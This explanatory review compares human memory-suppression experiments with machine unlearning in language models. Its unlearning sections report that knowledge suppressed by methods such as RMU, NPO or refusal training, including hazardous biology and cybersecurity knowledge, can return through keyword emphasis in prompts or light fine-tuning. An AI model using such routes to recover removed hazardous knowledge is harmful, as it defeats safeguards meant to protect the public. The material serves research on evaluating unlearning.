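# Collateral forgetting and rebound after suppression in humans and neural networks

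## What it means to suppress a memory or a concept

In humans, suppression is a deliberate attempt to keep a thought or memory out of mind. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained neural network lose chosen data or knowledge without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to about 2016, when engineers and policymakers looked for a way to honour the European "right to be forgotten". Researchers have since applied it to copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. In both fields, other memories or knowledge can disappear along with the target, which is called collateral forgetting, and the target can come back.

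In an example from *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019), a person learns the word pair *ordeal–roach*, and then an experimenter shows them *ordeal* and asks them not to think of *roach*. *On the role of inhibition in suppression-induced forgetting* compares the effort to pressing a "mental stop button". *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviewed these think/no-think experiments and found that people usually recall the suppressed words less well than words they learned at the same time and then left alone.

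In machine learning, *DETER* (2026) trained language models with up to a billion parameters and tried to suppress medical knowledge in them while preserving knowledge of biology. Medicine is the target, as *roach* is for the person. Biology is a neighbour, which is related knowledge that should be kept, as another insect on the list might be for the person.

### Weights, gradient steps and representations

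A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The adjustable numbers in this computation are its weights, or parameters. Training sets them. At each step a program measures the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that really followed, and finds the direction in which small changes to the weights would lower it. It then moves the weights a little that way:

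$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. Fine-tuning means taking more of these steps after the main training, usually on a smaller body of text.

The model turns its input text into successive lists of numbers, called representations, before producing an output. Similar inputs tend to produce similar representations, which lets the model apply what it learned from one sentence to another. It also means that the model rarely stores a fact separately from others. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can find and delete one item in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database.

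Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) analyzed a small model of factual recall in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Each fact has a key, which is a list of numbers for the subject of the question. The first layer of weights turns the key into a representation. A gradient step on fact *b* moves the representation of fact *a* in proportion to the overlap between their keys, $k_b^{\top}k_a$. The step therefore leaves *a*'s representation unchanged if the keys have no overlap, but shifts it along with *b*'s if the overlap is large. This is a simple possible cause of collateral forgetting.

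### How the main unlearning methods work

Most methods need a forget set, the examples that the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep. Leaving aside an optional penalty for straying far from the original weights, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common objective as a sum to make small:

$$\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{retain}}$$

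The first term decreases as the model forgets the data in the forget set, and the second decreases as the model performs better on the retain set. The two λs determine how much weight each term gets. The methods differ mostly in the first term.

**Gradient ascent** reverses the sign of the training step on the forget set, so the weights move toward higher loss and the text becomes less probable. The loss for a word with probability *p* is −log *p*, which is 0.7 at a probability of one half, 4.6 at one in a hundred, and grows without limit as *p* nears zero. The steps therefore keep changing the weights after the model has stopped producing the text, and *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes the method's tendency to wreck the whole model to this divergence. Gradient ascent also doesn't retrace the original training, because it starts from the finished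 weights, where the forget set already shares representations with everything else.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a milder version of gradient ascent. It gives each forget example less influence as the model's probability for that example falls relative to the original model's. Xu and colleagues report that NPO achieved a better balance between forgetting and retained ability than gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

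The **random labels** method pairs inputs from the forget set with randomly chosen answers, then trains the model on those pairs with ordinary gradient descent. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) adds this to gradient ascent for two reasons. A model can stop giving an unwanted answer by losing either that answer or the ability to write coherent text, and training on random but grammatical answers favours the first. Random answers also keep changing the weights when the gradient on the forget examples is too small for ascent to have much effect.

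**Disrupting representations** works inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It picks one layer, and in the notation of *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) it minimises roughly

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the layer's representation, $h_0$ the same layer's representation in the original model, *u* a fixed random vector, *c* its scale and α a weight. Text from the forget set, $x_f$, ends up near the meaningless vector *u*, so later layers receive noise where they used to receive content. Text from the retain set, $x_r$, should look as it did before. Applied to the model Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity and largely preserved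 accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Xu and colleagues add that the second term protects only the kind of text that the retain set happens to sample.

**Training to refuse** changes the model's reply without changing what it knows about the target. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning on questions about the target with answers like "I cannot provide information on that". It also describes counterfactual tuning, which trains the model to give a substitute answer instead of a refusal.

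Collateral forgetting and the return of suppressed knowledge are connected in practice. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing methods tend to fail in one of two ways. Either extra emphasis on the right keywords in a prompt brings back the lost answer, or the method disrupts the model's handling of the whole prompt and much else is lost too.

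### Suppression and removal

Suppression, in the general sense that covers people and networks, makes knowledge less likely to be expressed, whether or not the system still stores it. For example, a model that has learned to refuse may still store all the knowledge it declines to share. Removal eliminates the stored knowledge, so the system behaves as if it had never learned it.

For a network, "as if it had never learned it" has a precise meaning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", start from a training set *D* and a forget set *F* within it. The standard of comparison is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Exact unlearning requires

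$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where Θ′ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the probability distribution over the models that the procedure can yield. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two retrained models would differ from each other too. Approximate unlearning asks only that the distance between the distributions stay below some tolerance. One popular version requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

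$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, an observer could hardly tell which model had come from unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues argue that, by this standard, much of what the literature on language models calls unlearning does not qualify. Gradient ascent and NPO make certain outputs less likely, RMU obscures representations, counterfactual tuning overwrites answers, and refusal training teaches the model to decline. The usual metrics hide this because a model scores well on them by failing to reproduce a reference answer. A model retrained without the data might well get such questions partly right from other text it had read, so a model that gets them all wrong does not match it. A model may also refuse to repeat what it was trained on and still keep the skill it gained, for example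 after being trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning.

The obvious objection to this definition is that most researchers can't afford to retrain a leading model. Yoon and colleagues answer that a clearly stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study, is better than a looser definition. Bogen and colleagues point out that even with enough money, somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would leave pictures of people in Spiderman costumes, but removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would take out far more than anyone intended. A topic like medicine has no clear boundary either, so "a model that never learned medicine" describes many possible models.

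*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different definition, counting knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it while the weights stay fixed. RMU and NPO meet this definition, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge they removed. The retraining standard is stricter. If the fine-tuning restored more knowledge in the unlearned model than it taught a model retrained without the forget set, some influence of the forget set must have survived.

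Knowledge can survive a collapse in performance. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on new facts until it failed on many old ones. They then subtracted a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, and most of the lost recall returned, whereas subtracting a random direction of equal size did nothing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the same thing in small networks trained to stop reporting a feature of their input. In one group of these networks, restoring the saved value of an output bias (a number added to the output score) was enough to bring detection back.

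Psychologists have long distinguished between what memory stores and what a person can retrieve at a given moment. But they have no equivalent of a neural network retrained without the target data, because they cannot produce a version of the same person who never learned the word pair *ordeal–roach*. Instead, they compare suppressed items with baseline items, which the person learned with the others but neither practised nor suppressed, or they use a control group. These comparisons can show that suppression made a memory harder to recall, but not that the memory is gone.

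### Recovery and rebound

Recovery is a return toward the level before suppression, while rebound is a rise above the level in a comparable person or model that never suppressed the target. Suppose people recall 80% of the target words before suppression, 60% just afterwards and 72% a week later. The rise from 60% to 72% is recovery. If people who never suppressed the words recall 76% after the same week, there is no rebound. If ordinary forgetting has left them at 65%, the suppressors show a rebound of seven points, even though they recall less than they did before suppression.

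A network can recover beyond its original accuracy without rebounding. Suppose unlearning cuts a model's accuracy on medical questions from 60% to 35%, and fine-tuning on medical text then raises it to 66%. If a copy that never underwent unlearning reaches 70% after the same fine-tuning, the unlearned model has recovered but not rebounded.

Research on unwanted thoughts uses the same test. In "white bear" experiments, where participants try not to think about a white bear, Niczyporuk defines rebound as more frequent target thoughts after suppression than in a control group that never suppressed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition, counting a rebound only if a concept is easier to detect in a model's representations after an instruction to suppress it than after a plain mention.

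Even simple recovery of unlearned knowledge has to be established carefully. Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so a model that seems to recover knowledge may be learning it anew.

### How the two kinds of experiment correspond

| Part | Memory experiment | Unlearning experiment |
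|---|---|---|
| Target | The word a person keeps out of mind (*roach*) | The forget set, or the topic it stands for (medicine) |
| Neighbour | A related memory, such as another insect | Related knowledge to keep (biology) |
| Baseline items | Words learned with the others, then neither practised nor suppressed | Facts from the same training that appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set |
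| Same probe | The original cue (*ordeal*) | A question worded as it was during unlearning |
| Independent probe | A new cue for the same word (*insect, r…*) | A paraphrase, or another question with the same answer |
| Delay | Time between suppression and test | Further training on other material |
| Relearning | Studying some of the lost pairs again | Fine-tuning on part of the forget set, or on other text |

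The comparison between people and models is weakest in the row for delay, because a person keeps sleeping, talking and learning between two tests, while a stored model's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

A deeper difference is in how suppression is carried out. Niczyporuk uses the term only for efforts people make when an unwanted thought is about to intrude or has just done so. Bachfischer and Harris (2025), in *Controlling unwanted memories*, also describe memory control as something people direct according to their current goals. The person makes the effort at each reminder and can stop at any time. In unlearning, an engineer's program changes the weights from outside, and the changed weights then act on every later input, whether or not it relates to the target. Instructing a model in the prompt to avoid a concept is closer to human suppression because it leaves the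 weights unchanged. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) makes that comparison.

Other researchers have compared unlearning itself with human forgetting. *Learn to Forget* (2020) modelled an unlearning method on "active forgetting" in neuroscience, and *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) likens unlearning to motivated forgetting, in which people push away unpleasant memories. The most explicit link to think/no-think experiments comes from Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*. Their method minimises

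$$(1-\lambda)\,C(Y;S) + \lambda\, I(S';Z)$$

The first term penalises poor performance on the task *Y* using the released output *S*. In the second, *Z* marks whether the data come from the retain set alone or from the retain set mixed with the data to unlearn, and *I* measures how much an observer could learn about *Z* from *S′*, the output under audit. Xu and Strohmer call the first term "reinforce" and the second "blur". They liken reinforcing to practising what one wants to keep, and blurring to the way repeated suppression makes a memory less accessible.

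The two procedures are parallel in what they achieve. Xu and Strohmer tested theirs on tables of data and on images, which provides no evidence about how people suppress a word. Even within psychology, similar results are weak evidence of a shared cause. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, review three kinds of forgetting, which follow from denying an event, recalling related things and deliberate suppression. All three leave people with poorer memory, but the mechanisms may differ. For forgetting after denial, which has little or no neural evidence behind it, they write that behavioural data alone cannot separate inhibition from the rival explanations. Brains and networks differ even more. In the leading account of human suppression, the prefrontal cortex damps activity in the hippocampus, a structure involved in retrieving memories. In the networks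 that Palit and colleagues studied, old facts became unreachable because fine-tuning had pushed their representations in a common direction.

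## Experiments in which people suppress a learned memory

Suppression has to weaken a memory before it matters whether it also harms other memories or whether the suppressed one later comes back. Most of the evidence on whether suppression weakens a memory comes from the think/no-think procedure, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001. It measures how well people recall something they earlier tried to keep out of mind, whereas white bear experiments count unwanted thoughts.

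### The think/no-think procedure

Wessel, Albers and colleagues (2020) once repeated the original procedure as closely as they could with Dutch students, and they describe it in detail in *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression*. The person studies 50 word pairs, such as *ordeal–roach*, for five seconds each. An experimenter then shows each cue (*ordeal*), waits for the person to give the target (*roach*) and displays the right answer. They go through the list up to three times, stopping once the person gets at least half the targets right.

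In the think/no-think phase only the cues appear, for three seconds each. On think trials the person says the target aloud as quickly as possible. *Ordeal* is a no-think cue, so each time it appears the person keeps looking at it, says nothing and tries not to let *roach* come to mind. A beep sounds if they say *roach* anyway. Each cue comes up 1, 8 or 16 times, scattered among several hundred trials. Many later versions show think cues in green and no-think cues in red. The baseline items do not appear in this phase.

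Finally, the person tries to recall every target, whatever the earlier instruction was. People forget some words during the session anyway, so experimenters compare recall of suppressed words with recall of baseline words. If someone recalls 80% of baseline words and 74% of suppressed ones, suppression-induced forgetting is 6 percentage points. Comparing suppressed words with practised ones would exaggerate the effect, because practice improves recall. Experimenters rotate the word lists across participants so that the hard words don't all end up in one condition.

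Anderson and Green found such forgetting, and it increased with the number of suppression attempts.

### The same probe and the independent probe

If the final test shows *ordeal* again (the same probe) and the person can't produce *roach*, the failure has several possible causes. The link between the two words may have weakened. The person may have kept *roach* out of mind by thinking of an exam, so that *exam* now comes up instead. Or the memory of *roach* may itself have become less active, which psychologists call inhibition.

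Anderson and Green therefore added the independent probe, *insect–r*, which gives the category and first letter of the target, *roach*. People have not associated this new cue with distracting thoughts, and it can work even if the link from *ordeal* to *roach* has weakened. If they still recall fewer suppressed words than baseline words, the suppressed words themselves have probably become harder to retrieve. Anderson and Green found similar forgetting with both probes and attributed it to inhibition.

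The inference assumes that people answer using only the new cue. Someone who sees *insect–r* and searches the learned pairs until they reach *ordeal* is still using the old link.

For *Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021) recruited 497 people at a Chinese university and analysed recall from the 492 who finished. On the independent probe, people recalled 48% of baseline words, 42% of suppressed words and 43% of practised words, so practising a word lowered recall nearly as much as suppressing it. Liu and colleagues suggest that practice ties a word more closely to its original cue and makes it harder to recall from any other cue. Since practice presumably doesn't inhibit a memory, lower recall on the independent probe can't by itself prove inhibition.

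Lower recall on both probes is better evidence. With the original cue, people in the same experiment recalled 78% of baseline words, 84% of practised words and 70% of suppressed words.

Niczyporuk cites brain imaging and the "amnesic shadow" as further evidence for inhibition. The amnesic shadow is poorer memory for unrelated things that people saw close to a no-think trial. Nair and Reddy accept that the imaging fits an inhibitory account but caution that it does not establish that a single causal pathway produces all suppression-induced forgetting.

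### Direct suppression and thought substitution

Anderson and Green let people keep the target out of mind however they could. Later experimenters often prescribe a method. In direct suppression, the person blocks *roach* without replacing it with another thought. In thought substitution, the person thinks of something else, such as an exam, whenever *ordeal* appears.

The two methods should affect the probes differently. A substitute competes with *roach* when the cue is *ordeal*, but there is no obvious reason for it to interfere when the cue is *insect–r*. Direct suppression should lower recall on both probes if it inhibits *roach* itself. The largest meta-analysis of these experiments, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), fits this prediction: substitution instructions were associated with more forgetting on the same probe and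 less on the independent probe.

*Intentional Forgetting Needs Intentional Remembering*, by Singer, Darchi and colleagues, questions whether trying to suppress a memory is enough to cause forgetting. In the standard experiment, people retrieve some words (on "think" trials) and suppress others. Singer and colleagues found forgetting in this version, which 39 people completed, but not in a version without think trials. They conclude that competition from retrieved words is necessary. Baseline words face the same competition, so it can't be the only reason people recall suppressed words less often than baseline words. But if Singer and colleagues are right, part of the apparent effect of suppression is a side effect of retrieving other words.

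### How large the effect is

Clark and colleagues' meta-analysis, released in June 2025, combines 500 effects from 120 studies. The average effect was a *d* of about 0.20 to 0.40, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Forgetting was about 6 percentage points on the same probe, 5 to 6 on the independent probe, and 2 to 4 on recognition tests.

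Six points is a small loss for one person. In an experiment with 12 words in each condition, the average participant would lose about three-quarters of a word.

The effect also varied a good deal between studies, more than Clark and colleagues would expect from chance. Besides varying with the type of instruction, forgetting was greater in experiments with more suppression attempts, at least when memory was tested with the same probe. It was also greater when people suppressed memories from their own lives, or worries about the future, than when they suppressed words or images.

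An average of this kind can be too high if experiments that find no effect stay unpublished, and Wessel and colleagues found some signs of that. One researcher had mentioned four studies of autobiographical memory that showed no effect and were apparently never published as a separate article. An earlier meta-analysis of studies on psychological disorders also included 27 results for healthy control groups and estimated that about six more were missing.

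### Failures to replicate

In *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) reported three experiments with up to 16 suppression attempts per word. None produced reliable forgetting on either probe, and they concluded that the effect was not robust.

Wessel and colleagues reanalyzed five experiments that members of their group had run in the 2000s, three of them unpublished, and combined the data into four samples. They used a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable version of the statistics instead of choosing one. The versions differed in choices such as how to treat extreme scores and whether to adjust for the order of the tests. On the same probe, forgetting was significant in all versions for one sample, in 25 of 27 for another, in some for a third, and in only one for the fourth, which copied the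 original procedure most closely. On the independent probe, forgetting was not significant in most versions for most samples.

Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023), in *Suppression-induced forgetting*, ran a larger test with methods and analysis fixed in advance. An experimenter met each participant by video call. Participants learned every pair, then suppressed 12 of the targets 12 times each under direct suppression instructions. On the same probe, the 150 people in the final sample recalled 79.1% of baseline words and 78.6% of suppressed words (*d* = 0.03). On the independent probe, they recalled 73.9% and 72.8% (*d* = 0.06). The data were 7.8 and 5.7 times more probable, respectively, if suppression did nothing than if it caused forgetting (these ratios are Bayes factors). The procedure could detect a change in memory, since people recalled 98% of the practised words on the same probe.

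The table shows the percentages of baseline words and of suppressed words that people recalled, after 12 or 16 attempts at suppression.

| Study | People | Same probe: baseline, suppressed | Independent probe: baseline, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 492 | 78, 70 | 48, 42 |
| Wessel and colleagues, sample 1 | 49 | 86, 81 | 82, 82 |
| Sample 2 | 36 | 95, 91 | 69, 66 |
| Sample 3 | 68 | 86, 81 | 83, 80 |
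| Sample 4 | 80 | 84, 75 | 78, 79 |
| Wiechert and colleagues | 150 | 79, 79 | 74, 73 |

On the same probe, Wessel's four samples look less like failures than the significance tests suggest. The gap is in the same direction in all four, and its average, weighted by sample size, is about 6 points, the same as in the meta-analysis. Small samples explain much of the disagreement between tests, since a study of 40 people will miss a true *d* of 0.2 about three times in four. But on the independent probe, the weighted average in these samples is only about 1 point.

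Wiechert's result is harder to explain by sample size, since a study of 150 people would miss a *d* of 0.2 only about 30% of the time. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals are 0.20 and 0.24, so the data are compatible with an effect at the bottom of Clark's range but not near the top.

Wiechert and colleagues also found that the choice of words can create or hide an effect of this size. On the independent probe, the third of participants who were given one assignment of word lists recalled 71% of suppressed words and 81% of baseline words, which looks like strong forgetting. Participants given another assignment showed the opposite difference. Most of the discrepancy between the assignments came from the baseline words, because some lists were easier to recall than others.

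### Compliance and procedure

Defenders of the effect reply that people can't show the consequences of suppression if they didn't suppress. Participants have no personal reason to avoid thinking of a roach, and may occasionally check that they still remember the word. Liu and colleagues, including Anderson, asked people afterwards how often they had checked and scored the answers from 0 to 12. People who checked more tended to forget less (*r* = −0.21). Those who scored 3 or below showed forgetting on both probes, while the 39 people who scored 4 or more showed none. The 15 highest scorers recalled suppressed words better than baseline words on the same-probe test. Expecting a memory test was associated with more checking but made no difference to forgetting.

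This is a good reason to screen participants, but the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in forgetting. People also filled in the questionnaire after the memory tests, so those who had just recalled many red-cue words may have been more willing to admit that they had checked them.

Checking does not easily explain Wiechert's result either. That team had already excluded anyone who scored above 4 on a similar questionnaire, and the 63 people who reported perfect compliance still showed almost no forgetting (*d* = 0.05 and 0.08).

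The online setting is a more plausible explanation. Herholz's master's thesis, *Suppression-Induced Forgetting Online and In-Person*, reports that a laboratory replication by Wiechert's group did find significant forgetting. If the same procedure produces forgetting in a laboratory but not over video, the effect may be real but depend on close supervision or few distractions.

A larger test with about 4,000 people in 21 countries is under way. Afzali (2021) describes the plan to replicate the procedure with two kinds of instruction, thought substitution and thought avoidance. Kevin van Schie, a psychologist at Tilburg University, was listed to present the project at the Association for Psychological Science convention in Barcelona in May 2026. The results do not appear to be public yet.

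The evidence so far suggests a small average effect on the same probe, which some well-run experiments will fail to detect. The effect on the independent probe is less certain. Clark's average is nearly as large on the independent probe as on the same probe, but Wessel's and Wiechert's samples show very little effect, and even Niczyporuk, who considers suppression-induced forgetting well replicated, calls it less robust on the independent probe. The claim that suppression weakens the memory itself, and not only its link to one cue, depends heavily on the independent-probe effect.

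### Recall speed

A recall score shows only whether a person recalled a word, so it would miss a memory that had become slower to recall. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) looked for such a delay in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*. They taught 80 people 30 German word pairs and had them suppress ten of the targets ten times each. To account for differences between people and words, they measured how much each response time had changed since the last test in the learning phase.

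The 62 people with usable recordings took 0.35 seconds longer than before on suppressed words and 0.08 seconds longer on baseline words. The difference between the two was not significant, but response times varied so much that a small delay could have gone unnoticed. People were 0.35 seconds faster than before on practised words, a clear improvement over baseline words.

Ordinary recall was just as inconclusive. People recalled 87% of suppressed words and 89% of baseline words on the same probe. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the Bayes factor was close to 1, which is evidence neither for nor against forgetting. Half the participants had used thought substitution and half had tried to empty their minds, and forgetting did not detectably differ between the two groups. Wolsink and colleagues acknowledge that they could have improved the conditions by adding breaks,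 checking during the task that people followed the instructions, and screening for lack of sleep.

### Lower accessibility and erasure

Most suppressed words remain accessible. Liu's participants still recalled 70% of the words they had suppressed 12 times. Clark and colleagues found a smaller gap on recognition tests, where people see an item and judge whether they studied it, than on recall tests. This suggests that some words people can't recall are still in memory.

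Experiments with pictures can measure partial loss of a memory. In *Observing the suppression of individual aversive memories from conscious awareness*, 40 people learned to connect objects with unpleasant scenes, suppressed some of the scenes, and later described them all. Suppression reduced how often they identified the right scene and how many details they gave. They also recalled less of the gist, but this drop was not statistically significant. It was nearly as large as the other two (0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 and 0.34), so the experiment does not show that suppression spares the gist.

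Failing to recall *roach* from both *ordeal* and *insect–r* would not show that the memory had been erased, because the person might still recall it from a third cue, or might relearn *ordeal–roach* faster than a new pair. The standard procedure tests neither possibility. It also usually ends within a single session (about 75 minutes in Wiechert's experiment), so it can't distinguish a lasting loss from a brief one.

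## Experiments on forgetting that spreads to other memories

Think/no-think experiments usually test memory only for the word pairs people learned, so most of the evidence on collateral forgetting in people comes from two other designs. In one, people repeatedly retrieve some memories and later forget others that are related in meaning. In the other, people see new, unrelated pictures while they are suppressing words, and later forget the pictures.

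### Forgetting the neighbours of a practised word

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, introduced the procedure for studying the effect of retrieval. Thirty-six students studied six words from each of eight categories, in pairs such as *fruit–orange*, for five seconds per pair. They then practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, from cues such as *fruit–or*. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they took a surprise test in which they saw each category name and wrote down all the words they remembered from it.

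The students recalled 73.6% of the practised words and 48.4% of the baseline words, which came from categories they hadn't practised. They recalled only 37.5% of the neighbours, which were unpractised words from practised categories, such as *banana*. They had studied neighbours and baseline words equally, so practising *orange* must have made *banana* harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting.

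Interference theory has a simple explanation. Suppose the chance of recalling a word depends on how strong its link to the cue is, compared with all the cue's links together:

$$P(\text{banana}\mid\text{fruit}) = \frac{s(\text{banana})}{\sum_i s(i)}$$

Here *s* is the strength of the link between *fruit* and each word. If six fruits each have a link of strength 1, the chance that *fruit* brings up *banana* is one in six. If practice doubles the strength of the links to three other fruits, the total strength rises from 6 to 9. The chance of *banana* then falls to one in nine because the competing links are stronger, although its own link is unchanged.

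Anderson and colleagues tested this explanation by filling half the categories with typical members (*fruit–orange*) and half with less typical ones (*tree–hickory*). Under realistic assumptions, the formula implies that practice should reduce recall of the less typical words by at least as large a percentage as recall of the typical ones, but the reduction was smaller. Recall of typical neighbours was 40%, against 56% for typical baseline words, a reduction of 28%. For less typical words, the figures were 35% and 41%, a reduction of 15%. Inhibition would explain this pattern, because typical words come to mind during practice and people inhibit them to reach the right answer. Less typical words such as *hickory* are less likely to come to mind, so people have less need to inhibit them.

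### How large the effect is

The surprise test had a weakness because people who see *fruit* tend to write down the practised fruits first, and recalling those can itself make the others harder to recall. In another experiment, Anderson and colleagues fixed the order of recall by giving the first two letters of each word, and they still found forgetting.

But the order of recall matters a lot. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval*, combined 512 samples from 143 papers and found an average effect of *g* = 0.35 (*g* is *d* with a correction for small samples). The average was 0.50, or about 11 percentage points, when people could recall the words in any order, and 0.22, or about 4.5 points, when experimenters controlled the order. Much of the usual effect therefore arises during the final test. The remaining effect is about as small as suppression-induced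 forgetting, although the averages include some experiments designed to prevent the effect.

Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014), in *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, repeated the original experiment with 72 students and then with 140 people online. The students recalled 45% of baseline words and 41% of neighbours (*d* = 0.31), and the online group recalled 50% and 42% (*d* = 0.38). The effect is real, but these gaps of 4 and 8 points are well below the 16 points that the original experiment found for typical words, the only kind Rowland and colleagues used. They also let people recall words in any order, so the test itself may again have caused some of the loss.

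### Forgetting across category boundaries

If *orange* merely blocks *banana* when the cue is *fruit*, a different cue such as *monkey* should avoid the block. Think/no-think experiments use an independent probe for the same reason. In *On the status of inhibitory mechanisms in cognition*, Anderson and Spellman (1995) applied this reasoning to words that fit two categories. People studied *blood* and *tomato* as red things, and *radish* and *cracker* as foods. They then practised *red–blood*. A radish is red too, but people had learned *radish* as a food, and *food* was the cue on the test. Practising *red–blood* still lowered recall of *radish*. The practice hadn't strengthened any link to *food*, so Anderson and Spellman concluded that interference alone can't explain the result and that inhibition must be involved.

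Saunders and MacLeod (2006), in *Can inhibition resolve retrieval competition through the control of spreading activation?*, reported a similar spread in memory for stories. Readers forgot unpractised items from a practised set and also related items from sets they hadn't practised.

Murayama and colleagues found a small average effect (*g* = 0.16) across 67 samples that used some kind of independent probe. The 95% confidence interval (0.09 to 0.24) excludes zero.

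Rowland and colleagues tried to replicate one of Anderson and Spellman's experiments, with less encouraging results. In their materials, *saddle* and *belt* are leather things, while *sheet* and *pajamas* are cotton things. Practising *leather–saddle* should inhibit *belt*. Because belts and pajamas are both clothing, the inhibition might also reach *pajamas*. The 67 students recalled 50% of words like *pajamas*, and 52% of similar words with no such connection to a practised category. Rowland and colleagues call this result uninformative because it fits both a small effect and none. Forgetting within the practised category was also inconsistent. Compared with the unconnected words, students recalled fewer words like *belt* if they had also studied the related category (39% against 52%), but slightly more if they had not (56%).

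### Inhibition or interference

Interference depends on how strong the practised words become, while inhibition depends on the search for an answer. Murayama and colleagues grouped experiments in ways that help separate the two. The table gives the average forgetting of neighbours.

| What people did in place of ordinary practice | Samples | Average *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the words again without retrieving them | 17 | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) |
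| Tried to retrieve a word that doesn't exist | 11 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) |
| Retrieved the category name from the word | 7 | 0.37 (0.04 to 0.71) |

Studying *fruit–orange* again strengthens it, sometimes as much as retrieval does, but has little or no effect on memory for *banana*. No fruit begins with *wo*, so searching for one strengthens nothing, yet people later forget other fruits. Both results favour inhibition. Across studies that controlled the order of recall, the amount of strengthening did not predict the amount of forgetting, which also favours inhibition.

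The last row of the table fits this view poorly. When people see *fr–orange* and recall *fruit*, they strengthen the link without having to choose among fruits, so they should have nothing to inhibit. Some laboratories found no forgetting in this case, but others found a lot. Forgetting also occurs in categories that experimenters invent, such as the objects in one fictional person's house, even though we might expect little competition among items that had no earlier association with the category's name.

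The forgetting could also arise without inhibition or stronger competitors. On the test, *fruit* may remind people of the practice phase, in which *banana* never appeared, whereas the name of an unpractised category reminds them of the original list. But forgetting also occurs when people practise by coming up with new fruits that weren't on the list. They then know that the test covers only the original list, so they should search their memory of that list instead of the practice phase, yet the average effect is still 0.29.

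The usual objection to independent probes applies here too, since someone who sees *monkey* may silently think of *fruit* and use the old link from *fruit* to *banana*. Anderson replies that a second cue should help people recall *banana*, which would hide forgetting rather than produce it.

*Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* (Hulbert and Anderson, 2020) adds evidence from a much older kind of experiment. Students learned pairs such as *moss–north*, then learned *moss–damp* and practised recalling *damp* up to 12 times. They became worse at recalling *north*, even from a new cue unrelated to *moss*. Restudying *moss–damp* without retrieving it did not impair recall from the new cue. Hulbert and Anderson also cite work on rodents in which temporarily disabling the prefrontal cortex abolished retrieval-induced forgetting.

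Competition during the test and inhibition are compatible explanations, and the effect sizes suggest that both are partly right. Competition probably accounts for much of the forgetting in a typical experiment. Inhibition better explains the smaller loss that remains when experimenters control the order of recall or change the cue.

### When neighbours survive or improve

Retrieving one fact can also protect or even help another if a person has learned them as parts of a whole, which is called integration. In the experiments on text that Murayama and colleagues compared, retrieval practice caused forgetting when the sentences were in a disrupted order (*g* = 0.25), but not when the passage was coherent (*g* = 0.01). Each result comes from only seven samples.

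*Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation* (Oliva and Storm, 2022) describes Jason Chan's experiments, which were the first to separate the conditions under which practising some material helps or harms memory for related material. Participants read passages and practised answering some questions about them. Those who read the sentences in order, with instructions to connect them, and took the test a day later did 9 percentage points better on unpractised questions about the practised passage than on baseline questions. Those who read the sentences in random order and took the test after 20 minutes did 9 points worse. With sentences about the locations of objects, such as "The orange is in the fridge", the gain was 11 points and the loss was 7. Neither effect appeared clearly when participants connected the sentences but took the test after 20 minutes, or when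 they took it a day later without having connected them.

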